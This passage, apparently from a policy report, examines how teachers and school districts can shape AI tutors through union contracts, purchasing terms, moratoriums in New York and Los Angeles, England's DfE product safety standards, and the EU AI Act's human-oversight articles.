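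Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who has campaigned against AI in schools, told Keierleber that the Standard was "a giant nothingburger" that did not deal with pupils' well-being and learning. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, replied that the Standard lets the company "raise the bar" while lawmakers catch up. Smith has pointed to the audits and the yearly certification. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* reports that Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, applauded the unions' efforts.

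Clancy is right about learning, because none of the ten principles requires a company to show that pupils learn anything from its product, and the certificates and audits cover security, privacy and management. The criticism goes too far on well-being, because a ban on companion chatbots and limits on tracking would address some of what worries parents. The union does not treat the contracts as sufficient. Weingarten told Modan she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law".

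### Who signs for the school

A contract gives schools influence only if the person who chooses the tool can negotiate, and a teacher who signs up alone accepts the company's terms as they stand. In July 2026 Anthropic offered Claude for Teachers free to individual American teachers, who could sign up with a school email address and proof of their job. In *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026), Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's schools, complained that this would "completely skip over the role of district leaders".

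Privacy law makes the problem worse. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center told Langreo that, under the federal law on school records, a district decides whether a company may see pupils' data, and teachers can very rarely give permission themselves. Anthropic had promised from the start not to train its models on teachers' conversations, but in August it clarified that teachers who uploaded pupils' work without the district's approval might still break the law.

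Anthropic says it designed the product by listening to teachers. Its education lead, Drew Bent, said teachers had asked for tools closer to what they teach, so the company connected Claude to the standards of all 50 states and to published curricula. It also developed a set of teaching skills with Learning Commons, an initiative of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and had teachers validate them. The teachers' role here lies between consultation and inclusion. Dylan Kane, a mathematics teacher in Colorado who had not yet tried the product, doubted that a link to the standards mattered much. Kane thought it was more useful to know how this year's standards build on last year's and how to break them into manageable pieces.

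Districts could ask for more than the Standard contains, since it sets a minimum. A district buying an AI tutor might require that:

- its teachers can read and edit the tutor's instructions
- the company keeps the old model available until the district has rerun its stored conversations on the new one
- the company answers reports of a recurring teaching fault within a fixed time

None of these requires access to the model's training. Large districts would find them easier to obtain than small ones, which is a reason for states or unions to negotiate them once for everyone.

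Teachers' employment contracts can also include such terms. Weingarten expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026. The teachers' union in St Paul, Minnesota, already has language on AI in its contract. The union's president, Leah Van Dassor, said faster work was welcome as long as people still made the important decisions. A labour contract binds the school district, not the AI company, so it suits questions such as who is paid to read transcripts and whom the district blames when an AI tutor goes wrong.

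### Refusing to use AI tutors

Schools can also reject the product. In early September 2026 New York City, the country's largest school district, announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI. Keierleber says it covers elementary and middle schools, while Sparks says it also covers most high schools. Los Angeles, the second-largest district, followed within days with broad restrictions for pupils of all ages.

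Much of the pressure came from parents. Clancy became alarmed when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that AI-run reading assessments were replacing books in his classroom. In 2025 she joined other parents in demanding a moratorium, and in April 2026 more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called for a national one. The AFT describes New York's decision as an adoption of the union's framework. Its president did propose similar limits in May, but the parents' campaign started earlier.

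The two cities' decisions may have helped persuade Microsoft to sign its agreement with the union. The agreement came a week after New York's announcement, and Keierleber presents it as an attempt to calm the backlash. But the union says it had been negotiating for months, so the bans probably did no more than hasten the signing or strengthen the union's position at the end.

A school district that depends on one company for search, email and homework cannot easily refuse just one feature. After Los Angeles disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices, Google, the leading supplier of classroom technology in the United States, responded that districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine. On 1 December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

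A ban determines whether pupils may use AI and from what age. It does not change how an AI tutor teaches, and it prevents a teacher who has found a good one from using it. Pupils can still use a chatbot at home, where no teacher sees the conversation. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history in New York, said that pupils were worried about AI but used it anyway, so teachers needed to work with the companies.

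But a temporary ban gives someone the power to decide what must happen before it ends. Mulgrew, who supports New York's moratorium, wants teachers already trained in AI to review the products and judge what suits each grade "before we ever think about lifting" it. If the city agrees, those teachers would decide whether pupils need an AI tutor at all, a question that none of the design projects put to teachers as a group. The city could still overrule them, just as it could have imposed or lifted the ban without them.

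### England's standards and the EU's law

Contracts apply only to the schools and companies that sign them. England and the European Union instead have public rules, which differ in how binding they are and in the responsibilities they give teachers.

The Department for Education in England published its product safety expectations for generative AI in January 2025 and a revised version, now called standards, in January 2026. They cover what products for schools should do about filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance. The revision added standards on pupils' cognitive and emotional development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are guidance, not legislation, so they work mainly by giving schools a list to hold suppliers to.

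A company that sells a tool to schools is responsible for the whole product, including the foundation model that another company made. This gives small firms a reason to demand evidence from Google or OpenAI, although they have little power to get it. Under the standards, products should also log what pupils type, alert staff to harmful content and produce reports that non-specialists can understand. A teacher would learn from this that a pupil had asked about self-harm, but not necessarily that the tutor had taught the wrong subtraction method.

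The section on cognitive development deals more directly with teaching than anything in the American union's contract. Under it, products should make pupils think for themselves, for example by giving help in stages before a full answer. Officials have taken a side in the old argument about how much help pupils should get. Their rule is useful for a pupil who is stuck, but it does not specify when a pupil who has finished may go.

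The EU's AI Act is binding and carries fines. It puts the strictest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. In education, these include deciding on admissions, assessing what level of education a person should receive, watching for cheating in tests, and evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer the pupil's learning. A program that marks essays will therefore usually count as high-risk. A tutor that judges whether a pupil has mastered a topic and chooses the next task will quite possibly count too, while one that only explains things on request may not. The Act has exemptions for minor or preparatory tasks, but they do not apply to systems that build profiles of individuals.

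Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a school or an education authority, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and tell the provider about serious problems. A teacher assigned to oversee thirty simultaneous conversations could argue that the school had not provided the necessary support. The oversight requirement is the most useful wording in the Act for teachers because it makes the organisation legally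 responsible for the conditions they need for review.

| | England's product safety standards | EU AI Act, for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Government guidance | Law, with fines |
| Who must make oversight possible? | The supplier, through logs, alerts and reports | The provider, through the design of the system (Article 14) |
| Who must carry it out? | School staff | People whom the school or authority appoints (Article 26) |
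| Must anyone consult teachers on design? | No, though suppliers should test with a realistic range of users | No, though the Act encourages voluntary codes that promote participation |

Neither set of rules gives teachers a right to help decide how an AI tutor teaches. The closest EU provision only requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. It would cover software that rates teachers, but might not cover software that marks their pupils.

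The Act can also make a school responsible for design. An organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose its maker did not intend may take on the provider's duties. A school that told its staff to mark coursework with an ordinary chatbot could become legally responsible for ensuring that the chatbot's design allows human oversight, which it has no means of doing. A cautious school would buy a product designed for marking.

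The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed those for education to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better, so a European teachers' union could still bargain for a say in design, which the Act does not provide.
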